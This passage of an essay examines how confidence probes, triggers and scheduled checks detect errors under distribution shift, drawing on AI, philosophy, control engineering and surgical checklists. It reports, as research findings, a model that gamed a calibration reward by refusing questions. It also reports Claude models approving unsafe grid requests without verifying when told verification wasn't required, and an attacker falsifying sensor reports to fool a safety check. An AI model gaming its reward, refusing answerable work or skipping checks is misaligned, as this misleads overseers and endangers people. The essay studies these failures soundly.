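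The shift here was mainly in difficulty. The specialist questions were harder and had more options, but the medical facts and the task had not changed. A pedestrian in Paris faces a different kind of problem, in which the decision is easy but the usual answer is now wrong.

### Probes trained to detect errors

All the signals in the medical study came from the model's answers. A *confidence probe* instead uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers collect answers, mark them right or wrong, and train a small program to predict the mark from the hidden states. The probe is also a learned response, so the same shift that affects the model may make the probe less reliable.

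Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes. They scored each probe by how well its ranking of answers would let a system discard the unreliable ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of short-answer questions. The last column shows scores for a signal that needs no training, the probability the model gave to its own answer.

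| What the probe trained on | Probe, middle layer | Probe, top layer | Answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe performed best on familiar data but worse than the untrained signal everywhere else. The choice of layer made a modest difference on familiar data and a large one under shift, so a designer who tested only on familiar data could pick the wrong probe. On long answers, the same probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and no more than 0.12 elsewhere, while the answer's probability was no better than chance even on familiar data. These scores depend partly on how the researchers judged correctness. The middle-layer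 probe kept more of its ranking ability when a language model did the judging.

Stacey and colleagues also investigated why the probes failed. A new probe trained on the unfamiliar data could still do well, so the hidden states still contained the information about correctness. But the pattern that went with a right answer had changed, so the old probes were relying on the wrong pattern.

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) found a similar reversal between two kinds of model that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, the confidence of a model that labels text directly had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.801 for a small model that writes out its answers. On two unfamiliar kinds of text, the first model's AUROC fell to 0.633 and 0.615, and the second's fell to 0.690 and 0.721.

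### A probe can learn the average

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict, before a model answers a question, how often it would be right in 100 attempts. Each probe's score is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual rates, so lower is better. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b, with its accuracy on each test in brackets.

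| Probe trained on | SimpleQA (4%) | GSM8K (96%) | MATH (96%) | GPQA (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.227 |
| TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.151 |
| Random predictions | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.239 |

The SimpleQA probe did far worse than random numbers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model fails almost every SimpleQA question, so a probe can score well there by always predicting failure. Doing the same on GSM8K, where the model nearly always succeeds, produces an error close to the maximum. The GSM8K probe wrongly predicted success on SimpleQA. That mistake is more dangerous if the probe is used to trigger deliberation, because the model would not reconsider almost any of its wrong answers.

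The probe trained on TriviaQA, where the model is right 65% of the time, beat random predictions on every test. A training set with plenty of right and wrong answers probably forces a probe to learn something about individual questions. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a probe trained on competition maths, which also contains many failures, did very badly on SimpleQA.

A probe whose average confidence is wrong might still rank questions correctly, and this score doesn't measure ranking separately. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Confidence Before Answering*. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on maths had an AUROC of 0.84 on maths but only 0.62 on programming and 0.64 on factual questions. Its ranking was therefore weaker outside maths, though still better than chance (0.5).

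### When the gains carry over

Probes degrade less when only the details of a task change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes for one kind of mistake, mixing up which item in a text goes with which. With new names, new surrounding prose or more distracting material, an unchanged probe remained more informative than the model's own confidence in all six models. With two of these changes at once, it remained more informative in five. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) changed the programming language. The AUROC of a probe for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.76 to 0.67, still slightly above the 0.64 of the model's confidence. The AUROC of two methods meant to isolate the parts of the hidden states that causally affect the answer fell only to 0.73. With a second model, the AUROC of every trained method fell by between 0.07 and 0.12.

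Many of the most encouraging results concern calibration, which can improve without any gain in sensitivity. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models that judge which of two responses is better, then applied them to two new benchmarks. On the harder one, JudgeBench, the gap between confidence and accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was 0.145 using the judge's stated confidence and 0.077 using the probe. On the easier one, RewardBench, the probe did worse, with a gap of 0.067 compared with 0.045 for stated confidence.

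Radharapu and colleagues explain that their probes tend to report low confidence. This puts confidence closer to accuracy on hard questions, where judges make many mistakes, and further from it on easy ones. A probe could therefore look robust because its general level of confidence happened to be close to the judge's accuracy on the new test.

The CALIBER results show the same separation within one model. Finlay and colleagues trained their models to state confidence before and after reasoning. They rewarded the first estimate for matching the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. They trained only on maths, but on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.419 to 0.093. Its AUROC went from 0.584 to 0.585. The model's stated confidence had fallen closer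 to its overall accuracy on science questions, but was no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The larger model improved on both counts. Its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731 on GPQA and from 0.597 to 0.857 on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions. Training on one subject can therefore produce confidence scores that help distinguish correct from incorrect answers in another, at least in some models. Simpler training schemes that used a single estimate achieved about the same AUROC.

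Stacey and colleagues combine two confidence signals that fail on different inputs. Their method relies on a probe for inputs similar to the probe's training data, and shifts towards the answer's probability as inputs become less familiar. For Llama on short answers, this scored 0.66 in distribution and between 0.57 and 0.61 under shift, keeping the probe's advantage while avoiding most of its losses. The method uses novelty to decide how much to rely on each signal, so novelty doesn't have to identify errors itself. It did not help with long answers, where the answer's probability was uninformative, and it needs a batch of inputs at once to compare their scores.

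### What fine-tuning does to uncertainty

Ordinary training can remove the uncertainty used to trigger deliberation. It rewards a model for giving the labelled answer as high a probability as possible, even after the model already gets the example right. Xie and colleagues followed an image classifier through 200 rounds of training. Calibration was best around round 60. After that, accuracy improved only a little, while the model gradually became almost as confident about images it had found ambiguous as about clear ones. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions.

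Reinforcement learning for accuracy can similarly make confidence signals less reliable. In Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on maths from 76% to 79% but lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.644 to 0.502. The larger model's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.597 to 0.509. However, Li and colleagues found hardly any change on maths in a 7-billion-parameter model, though they found a sharp fall in a 3-billion-parameter one.

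Some of the lost information may remain inside the model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in words with their internal confidence, and found that the two agreed only weakly on individual questions. Models tuned to follow instructions often still expressed too much confidence.

Xie and colleagues tried to preserve the early uncertainty. They save a copy of the model from the point where its calibration is best, then train again with penalties for moving too far from the copy's predictions and from the confidence estimated from its internal features. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B this way on easy science questions and tested it on commonsense questions. The calibration error was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 25.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was about the same. Detection of unfamiliar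 images improved much less, with an average AUROC gain of 1.3 percentage points.

Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence can teach it to fail. Li and colleagues first trained a model for accuracy, then only for confidence that matched its success rate. Given a simple vector problem, the resulting model reported a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. This earned a high reward because a model that refuses every question can predict its own failure perfectly.

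Training both abilities together, with separate rewards for the confidence and the answer, prevented this. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on maths, had an AUROC of 0.71 on maths, lower than the probe's 0.84, but it still had 0.72 on programming and 0.69 on factual questions. Its maths accuracy was two to four points lower than that of a model trained only for accuracy.

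## Is the trigger itself another learned default?

A distribution shift can mislead a confidence probe along with the model it monitors. The same could be true of any trigger. The worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A trigger must cost less than the deliberation it starts.
2. It must therefore be a fixed response to certain cues, which learning, evolution or a designer has set in advance.
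3. Cues that went with errors in the past may not go with them in a new situation.
4. A change that defeats the default tends to defeat the trigger too, because both draw on the same experience or the same internal representation.
5. A trigger therefore gives no assurance in the situations where it matters most.

Some of the earlier results fit this pattern. The CoinRun agent rarely asked for help at the misplaced coin, and the medical model's confidence was useless on the specialist questions, where looking things up helped most. De Neys also asked how deliberation can start before it has produced anything, but he was asking where the competing answer comes from. Here we can assume that a trigger exists and works well in familiar situations, and ask whether it still works in unfamiliar ones.

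### The regress in Ryle and Lipman

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that people act intelligently only if they first consider a suitable rule and then apply it. Ryle pointed out that people can also consider rules well or badly. A hero about to save someone from a river doesn't recall a cooking recipe, so picking a relevant rule already takes some intelligence. If that intelligence had to come from considering yet another rule, nobody could ever begin to act. Ryle concluded that people can act intelligently without theorising first.

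The argument about triggers starts from the same point as Ryle's regress, since deliberation can't always start deliberation. But Ryle wasn't proposing a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that recent writers often misuse him, partly by ignoring his arguments about how people use mental concepts. His regress also doesn't show how reliable an unplanned response will be.

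Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, addressed the version of this problem that troubles economists. Suppose someone can have $100, or can take a gamble that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. They can see the number, so in one sense they have all the information they need, but checking whether it is prime is hard. They could guess, start calculating, or buy a book of algorithms to find a better method. Each option raises new doubts, such as whether the book will help, and there may be further ways to resolve those.

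Lipman proved that if a theorist keeps adding options and the doubts that come with them, the process eventually reaches a set that already contains every available way of resolving the doubts about its own members. The proof continues past the infinite sequence of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, because a procedure could draw on calculations from all of those levels and so belong to none of them. Only the theorist has to carry out this expansion, while the person choosing just takes whichever option in the final set looks best.

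So an agent with limited reasoning can choose how to reason without contradiction. But the theorem takes the agent's perceptions as given, and Lipman accepts that they "may be seriously flawed". It proves that a suitable set of procedures exists without showing how to construct it, and no procedure in the set can resolve the uncertainty about itself. If looking right at a Paris kerb and then stepping out seemed the best option to the visitor, the theorem is satisfied and the regress ends, even though the visitor walks in front of a car.

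### What a trigger can cost

The earlier worked example shows how much less effort than deliberation a trigger must take (premise 1). When a tenth of decisions are shifted cases, a trigger that took no effort and caught all of them would beat the default by 0.05 per decision. The trigger runs on every decision, whether or not it fires, so its effort can subtract at most 0.05 each time, half of the 0.1 that deliberation subtracts. A trigger as laborious as deliberation would therefore do worse than the default.

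This premise holds, at least when decisions are frequent and most of them are familiar. But a trigger can take little effort to run without depending on the learned default. A smoke alarm, for example, uses little power and works without any of the cook's experience.

### Triggers that need no learning

An impasse is a difficult case for premise 2, that a trigger is a fixed response set in advance. Soar detects a tie when its comparison procedure finds no preference between the options, even if no programmer had imagined those options, so it doesn't have to learn what a tie looks like. The procedure is fixed in the sense that a designer built it, but the designer didn't have to predict which situations would cause trouble.

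Practice can remove this protection, as chunking does in Soar, and an impasse can't reveal knowledge that is present but has become wrong.

"Fixed" is also too strong for some learned responses. Ryle contrasted habits, which people acquire by drill, with skills, which they acquire by training. Most adults walk along a pavement without minding their steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks on a dark, windy night tests the ground, stays ready for emergencies and learns from each slip. Learning can also keep adjusting a trigger. People in the Stroop experiments who had learned to exert control in the wrong places improved with feedback. This helps them recover from a change, but it requires feedback and doesn't prevent the first few errors.

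### When monitoring becomes automatic

In the thesis *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) argues that people learn to monitor and control their own thinking much as they learn other skills. They begin with explicit instructions, such as "notice when your attention wanders". Practice gradually turns these into if–then routines, which eventually run quickly and often without conscious access. Conway-Smith calls the deliberate kind of monitoring Type 2 metacognition and the automatic kind Type 1.

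This is mostly good, since automatic monitoring is faster and takes less effort, but it can also turn a deliberate check into a default. Suppose the British pedestrian moves to Paris and asks at every kerb which way the traffic runs. After a year, they may just glance left without asking, and do the same on their first trip back to Britain, where the nearest traffic comes from the right.

Conway-Smith distinguishes skill from rigid habit by its flexibility, which lets monitoring adapt as conditions change. This theory is supported by computational models, but experiments would be needed to show how well automatic monitoring keeps working after a change like the trip home.

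### Cues that the world supplies

Premise 3, that old signs of error may stop indicating error, is most convincing for cues whose link with error depends on the training conditions. For example, quick answers tend to be right only while familiar problems keep their familiar answers. Lack of progress is a more general sign, since a driverless vehicle that should be moving and isn't has a problem even in a desert it has never visited. Prediction error is similarly general, because a mismatch between what a system predicted and what it observed means the prediction was wrong in any environment.

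These cues can miss failures because they depend on what the system expects. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin still reached the wall as usual, so an expectation of reaching the wall would have been met. Many prediction errors also don't matter. Someone watching rain on a window will mispredict the path of nearly every drop and has no reason to reconsider anything. A designer still has to choose which expectations count and how long the system can go without progress before it reconsiders.

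### How far failures coincide

Most of the argument's weight rests on premise 4, that a change which defeats the default tends to defeat the trigger as well. Suppose that in some new kind of situation the default is wrong in 20% of cases. Suppose also that the trigger is blind in 20%, meaning that it wouldn't fire there even if the default were wrong. The damage comes from cases where both happen. If p is the rate of each failure and r is the correlation between them, the share of such cases is

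p² + r × p(1 − p)

| Correlation (r) | Cases where both fail | Share of the default's errors that the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (never fail together) | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 20% | 100% |

The trigger fails equally often in every row, but it detects all of the default's errors in the first row and none in the last. Premise 4 is in effect the claim that real triggers tend to resemble those near the bottom of the table.

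Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, modelled this problem within one person. One signal determines a choice, such as whether a pattern is moving left or right, and another determines confidence in that choice. If the two signals are identical, confidence in a two-way choice never falls below 50%, because evidence favouring the other answer would have changed the choice. The person can therefore be unsure but can never conclude that the choice was probably wrong.

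When the signals differ, the second can expose a mistake in the first. In simulations where about 84% of choices were right, the model detected errors best when its confidence signal was accurate. It detected fewer as the correlation between the signals rose, and none once they were identical.

Even a single shared signal is of some use when errors come from weak evidence, because a trigger with a confidence threshold of 80% can still fire when confidence is close to 50%. The trigger fails when the evidence is strong but misleading, such as when a kerb in Paris looks like one in London.

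In people, the two signals probably overlap a good deal. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) conclude that confidence and error monitoring both rely on further processing within the systems that made the original decision. They caution that this research has concentrated on simple, isolated decisions.

Programs written by different authors may not fail independently either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using various models to write 48 programs in three programming languages and running them all on the same million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases,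 compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Backups still helped when their failures were partly correlated. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible trios never failed. But the same figures imply that the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently.

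### A check with its own evidence

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured what a trigger gains from separate evidence, using a simulated local power grid with many solar installations. An AI agent or another program requests permission for some installations to export more power, which raises the voltage. A check predicts whether the voltage will stay within its limit and, in the new design, passes rejected requests to a human operator.

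The standard check and the agent use the same estimate of the grid's condition. Xia simulated an attacker who falsified the solar units' reports just enough to hide the danger. Without this attack, the standard check would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 3% |
| Standard, reading some solar units again | 94% | 3% |
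| Standard, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Standard, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| With separate meters and a small test | 3% | 22% |

Reading the solar units again hardly helped, because the attacker supplied the same false values. A limit strict enough to stop most unsafe requests also rejected every safe one. The last check added the predicted voltage rise to readings from four customer meters that the attacker couldn't alter, and rejected the request if any total was too high. This took 0.2 milliseconds, so a trigger can be both fast and independent. The check's 22% false alarm rate is high partly because Xia chose requests close to the limit.

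The separate evidence also had to be able to override the shared estimate. When Xia mixed the four readings into that estimate instead, the false data outweighed them. At the same false-alarm rate, mixing let through 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct comparison let through 8%.

Meters that are unaffected by one fault may still be affected by another. In some tests without an attack, the grid's records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of three electrical phases, and the customer meters relied on the same records. Checking the meters still reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 28%. Adding a small test, which applied part of the requested increase and measured the response, reduced them to 12%.

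### When deliberation repeats the mistake

A well-timed trigger doesn't help if deliberation then makes the same mistake as the default. If the shift in the worked example also cut deliberation's accuracy from 90% to 40%, escalating would be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The default also achieves 0.3 in those cases, so even a perfect trigger would add nothing.

Escalating from one language model to a larger one carries this risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research finding that, across many pairs of models, errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. It adds that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. The larger model may still be much more accurate, but its second opinion is less independent than it seems.

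Deliberation can do better when it has access to other evidence. In Xia's tests, a script that trusted the grid estimate carried out every unsafe request under attack. Three Claude models received the same estimate but could also read the customer meters, and did so in at least 89% of runs. None of their decisions under attack caused a violation, although Xia had predicted they would fail like the standard check.

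The models' good record depended on their choosing to verify. When Xia added a note saying verification wasn't required, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places.

### Adding a second trigger

If one trigger can fail silently, perhaps another should check it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten AI safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they coincided perfectly, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards would add nothing. Dung and Mai also compared seven AI safety techniques across seven general ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses.

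A second trigger that learned from the same data as the first would probably miss the same cases. Using the existing trigger more strictly doesn't help either. In another of Xia's experiments, two Claude models had the improved check as an optional tool and called it in at least 93% of runs. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from requests that the check had passed.

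Engineers of safety-critical systems end the regress by relying on simpler ones. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would require an almost complete understanding of a critical part's behaviour, which they consider infeasible for an AI component. They propose guarding the component with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some of them conventionally engineered.

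Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied the case where one system is complex and the other is so simple that it may have no faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe the resulting bound:

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(simple system is not perfect)

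Suppose the complex system fails in one case in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains a fault. The chance that both fail in a given case is then at most 1 in 100,000. This bound assumes the worst, that a simple system with any fault fails whenever the complex one does. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates instead would be a mistake, because a case that makes one fail may well make the other fail too.

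"Perfect" here means perfect at doing what the designers specified. A timer that fires after ten seconds without movement might never malfunction, but it would not fire for the visitor stepping into a Paris street, because the visitor is moving.

### Correlated failure rather than impossibility

The more a trigger shares with its default, whether training data, inputs, internal features or a goal, the more of the default's errors it is likely to miss after a change. The argument supports this claim but doesn't prove that triggers must fail in new situations, since premise 4 describes a tendency and Xia's meters are an exception to it.

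A trigger's overall error rate doesn't show whether it fails in the same cases as the default, because triggers with the same rate could catch all of the default's failures or none of them. To find out, designers need to collect cases where the default failed after a change and count how many the trigger missed. They can do that only for changes that have already happened or that somebody thought to simulate. For other changes, they need a reason to expect the trigger and the default to fail in different cases. For example, the trigger might use a separate sensor, or a pedestrian visiting Paris might cross the road with a companion who grew up there.

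## Deliberation on a fixed schedule

*Scheduled deliberation* begins at fixed times or steps, or for certain kinds of decision, whether or not anything signals a problem. For example, a visitor to Paris could make it a rule to stop at every kerb and work out which way the traffic runs. The rule doesn't depend on feeling doubt, so it would protect even a distracted visitor, as long as they remember to follow it.

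An agent on a fixed schedule can deliberate at every step, as many language-model agents do, or at every tenth step. It can deliberate at specified kinds of decision, as a surgical team does when it pauses before the first cut. It can also deliberate at random times. This follows no timetable, but it shares the main advantage of the other schedules, which is that the situation doesn't affect when the agent deliberates.

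A fixed schedule shares no training data, inputs or goals with the learned response, so a change that misleads the learned response doesn't prevent scheduled deliberation. This helps explain why the CoinRun agent did better when it asked for help at random than when it relied on its own uncertainty, and why constantly looking things up did better than every confidence rule on the specialist medical questions.

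One drawback of a fixed schedule is that most checks only confirm what the default would have done anyway. An error that starts just after a check continues until the next one. Constant replanning can make an agent keep changing course, which is one reason the game-playing models did better when they planned every few steps than at every step. A review that people repeat hundreds of times can become automatic, like any other monitoring.

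### When to reconsider a plan

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that the world can change while an agent is still thinking. They argue that plans are useful partly because they limit further thought. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting can concentrate on how to get there and ignore anything that clashes with it. They would lose this benefit if they reopened the decision at every opportunity, but would ignore good reasons to change if they never reopened it.

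Bratman and colleagues propose an agent with a filter that blocks any new option incompatible with its plans. An override runs alongside the filter and triggers deliberation on blocked options that meet conditions set by the designer. Bratman and colleagues call the agent *cautious* when an incompatible option sets off the override and *bold* when it doesn't.

They illustrate this with a robot that has come to fix a faulty computer display and has brought a new picture tube.

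| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | What happens | Was that worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | It turns the contrast up and saves a tube | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but the gain is smaller than the cost of working this out | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It replaces the tube, as planned | No |
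| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | It uses its own tube | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | No | It uses the worse tube | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would displace important work | No | It uses the worse tube and gets on with its other jobs | Yes |

The second and third rows are false alarms and the fifth is a miss. Bratman and colleagues point out that adjusting the override to prevent one kind of error increases the risk of the other. They add in a footnote that with a perfect override, which would fire only when deliberation was going to lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option.

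A proposal in another footnote is to let the agent adjust its override, so that it fires less often after too much fruitless deliberation and more often after too many missed opportunities. But missed opportunities are hard to count because the agent never examined them, just as it is hard to count the times surgeons should have slowed down but didn't.

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette then built a simulation for comparing such policies. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a robot that earns points in an unpredictable environment by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Researchers can adjust the robot and its environment. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend largely on the environment.

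Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to test how often agents should reconsider their plans. Their most cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity, and their boldest finished the current plan before reconsidering. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they could stop pursuing a hole that had disappeared and notice a new one.

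Both policies schedule reviews at fixed intervals, either after every step or after every whole plan. The best interval depends on how fast the world changes, so an interval chosen for a slowly changing world will be too long for a quickly changing one. A schedule can therefore become outdated too, although the next review will still happen.

### Acting at fixed times or when the error grows

Control engineers face a similar choice. A controller measures something, such as the temperature of a tank, and corrects it when it drifts. According to Åström and Bernhardsson (2003), in *Systems with Lebesgue sampling*, digital controllers normally take measurements at regular intervals, which greatly simplifies the mathematics. A controller can instead act only when a measurement passes a limit. Åström and Bernhardsson showed in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic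 systems* (2002) that this event-based method performs better for some simple systems.

The simplest case shows how much better. Suppose an error drifts at random, so that its variance grows by 1 every second, and each correction resets it to zero. With a correction every h seconds, the variance climbs steadily from 0 to h, so it averages

h / 2

Now suppose the controller acts only when the error reaches +a or −a. A drift of this kind takes a² seconds on average to get there, and the variance averages a² / 6. To make the same number of corrections as before, the controller needs a² = h, which gives an average variance of

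h / 6

Periodic correction therefore leaves three times as much variance for the same number of corrections. It wastes some corrections on errors that are still small and leaves some large errors uncorrected until the next scheduled time.

This comparison assumes that the sensor reads the whole error. Suppose instead that the error has two independent parts and the sensor reads only one, though each correction still removes both. The table gives the average variance when the controller corrects the error once every six seconds on average.

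| Share of the drift that the sensor misses | Corrections at fixed times | Corrections when the reading passes a limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| A quarter | 3 | 2 |
| Half | 3 | 3 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 4 |
| All | 3 | Grows without limit |

Once the sensor misses more than half of the drift, the fixed timetable is better. The event-based controller sometimes waits a long time because the visible part of the error happens to stay small while the invisible part keeps growing. In the last row, the controller never acts.

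A confidence score is a sensor in this sense. In familiar situations it may reflect much of the error that matters, which would make using it to trigger deliberation more efficient than deliberating on a fixed schedule. The misplaced coin in CoinRun was closer to the case in the last row, because the agent's uncertainty hardly changed in response to it.

### Surgical checklists

Hospitals have tested compulsory pauses on a large scale. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes how eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, checking that any necessary antibiotics have been given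 within the past hour, and counting the sponges.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. They did not randomise, because staff who used the checklist in one operating room would have carried the habit into others. Something else could therefore have contributed to these improvements, although the study lasted less than a year and the types of patient hardly changed.

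Results from individual hospitals suggest more than one explanation. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Another hospital was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of its patients. That figure stayed the same, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused this fall, it must have worked through something other than those steps, such as the team briefings. Haynes and colleagues also mention that people may do better when they know others are watching.

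A much larger study found almost no effect. David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. This study wasn't randomised either, but it was easily large enough to detect a fall in complications as large as the one Haynes and colleagues reported.

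Randomised trials haven't settled how effective the surgical checklist is. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, describes a trial in India that randomly assigned 700 patients. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems fell with the checklist, but the overall complication rate did not. In a trial of 4,475 operations in Norway, five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order, and complications fell. But the researchers left out the 25.6% of checklist-phase operations in which staff hadn't complied. If teams skip the checklist mainly when they are rushed, leaving out those operations makes the checklist look more effective than it is. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, rates many studies as having an unclear or high risk of bias.

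The disagreement makes more sense if a checklist helps mainly by getting people to take steps they already know they should take. It would then help a lot where staff often forget the antibiotics, but very little where they rarely do. It also can't help if staff tick the boxes without checking. Getting staff to carry out known steps is quite different from getting them to notice that a familiar response no longer fits.

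### Pauses before a diagnosis

Diagnosis is a closer match, because the doctor may have the wrong idea and has to use the pause to find a better one. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), doctors and medical students worked through ten cases designed to mislead them. Half had to complete a short checklist after each case, answering whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst-case scenario would be.

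The group with the checklist averaged 2.8 correct answers, compared with 3.1 for the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three quarters of the people who started dropped out or gave unusable answers. That left 76 people, and the researchers had wanted about 168, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The checklist group took only 8% longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through it. Doctors who used the checklist in separate interviews felt it had improved their thinking.

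Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, studied what people should do during a pause. They randomly divided 90 medical students into groups, and each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received only a prompt to write down and rank the possible diagnoses. Others also received a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the correct diagnosis for half of the patients.

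| Help given | Right diagnosis | Average confidence (10–100) | Minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt, and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt, and a list without it | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The prompt alone made no significant difference. The list helped a great deal, but only when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, students took longest and did no better than those without help, yet they were significantly more confident. Kämmer and colleagues had warned them that the list might not include the correct diagnosis.

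People have to write a list of this kind in advance, so it is likely to lack the answer to a truly new situation. It can also make them more confident in a wrong answer. Scheduled deliberation guarantees that people will think at a certain moment, but they still need the knowledge to reach a better answer.

Even a well-placed pause helps only if people use it. In a study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, clinicians were prompted to reconsider the first diagnosis when a patient came back within two weeks of an urgent care visit, because a return can be a sign that the diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians responded to about 60% of the prompts and reported changing what they did 13% of the time.

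### When a schedule beats a trigger

We can use the numbers from the earlier worked example to calculate how unreliable a trigger must be before a fixed schedule does better. Each unnecessary check loses 0.15, and each decision left to the default after a change loses 0.5.

Suppose that a change comes after every 1,000 familiar decisions and lasts for 200. A single check is enough to reveal it, and the agent then deliberates until the change is over. A trigger that catches the change at once loses nothing. One that misses it loses 200 × 0.5 = 100. If m is the share of changes that the trigger misses, and it never gives a false alarm, its average loss per change is

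100 × m

A schedule that checks every k decisions always catches the change, after an average of (k − 1) / 2 decisions. Its loss is

0.5 × (k − 1) / 2 + 0.15 × 1,000 / k

The first part is the damage done while waiting for a check, and the second is the effort spent on unnecessary checks.

| Check every | Loss from waiting | Loss from unnecessary checks | Total | The schedule is better if the trigger misses more than |
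|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decision | 0 | 150 | 150 | Never better |
| 5 decisions | 1 | 30 | 31 | 31% |
| 25 decisions | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12% |
| 100 decisions | 24.75 | 1.5 | 26.25 | 26% |

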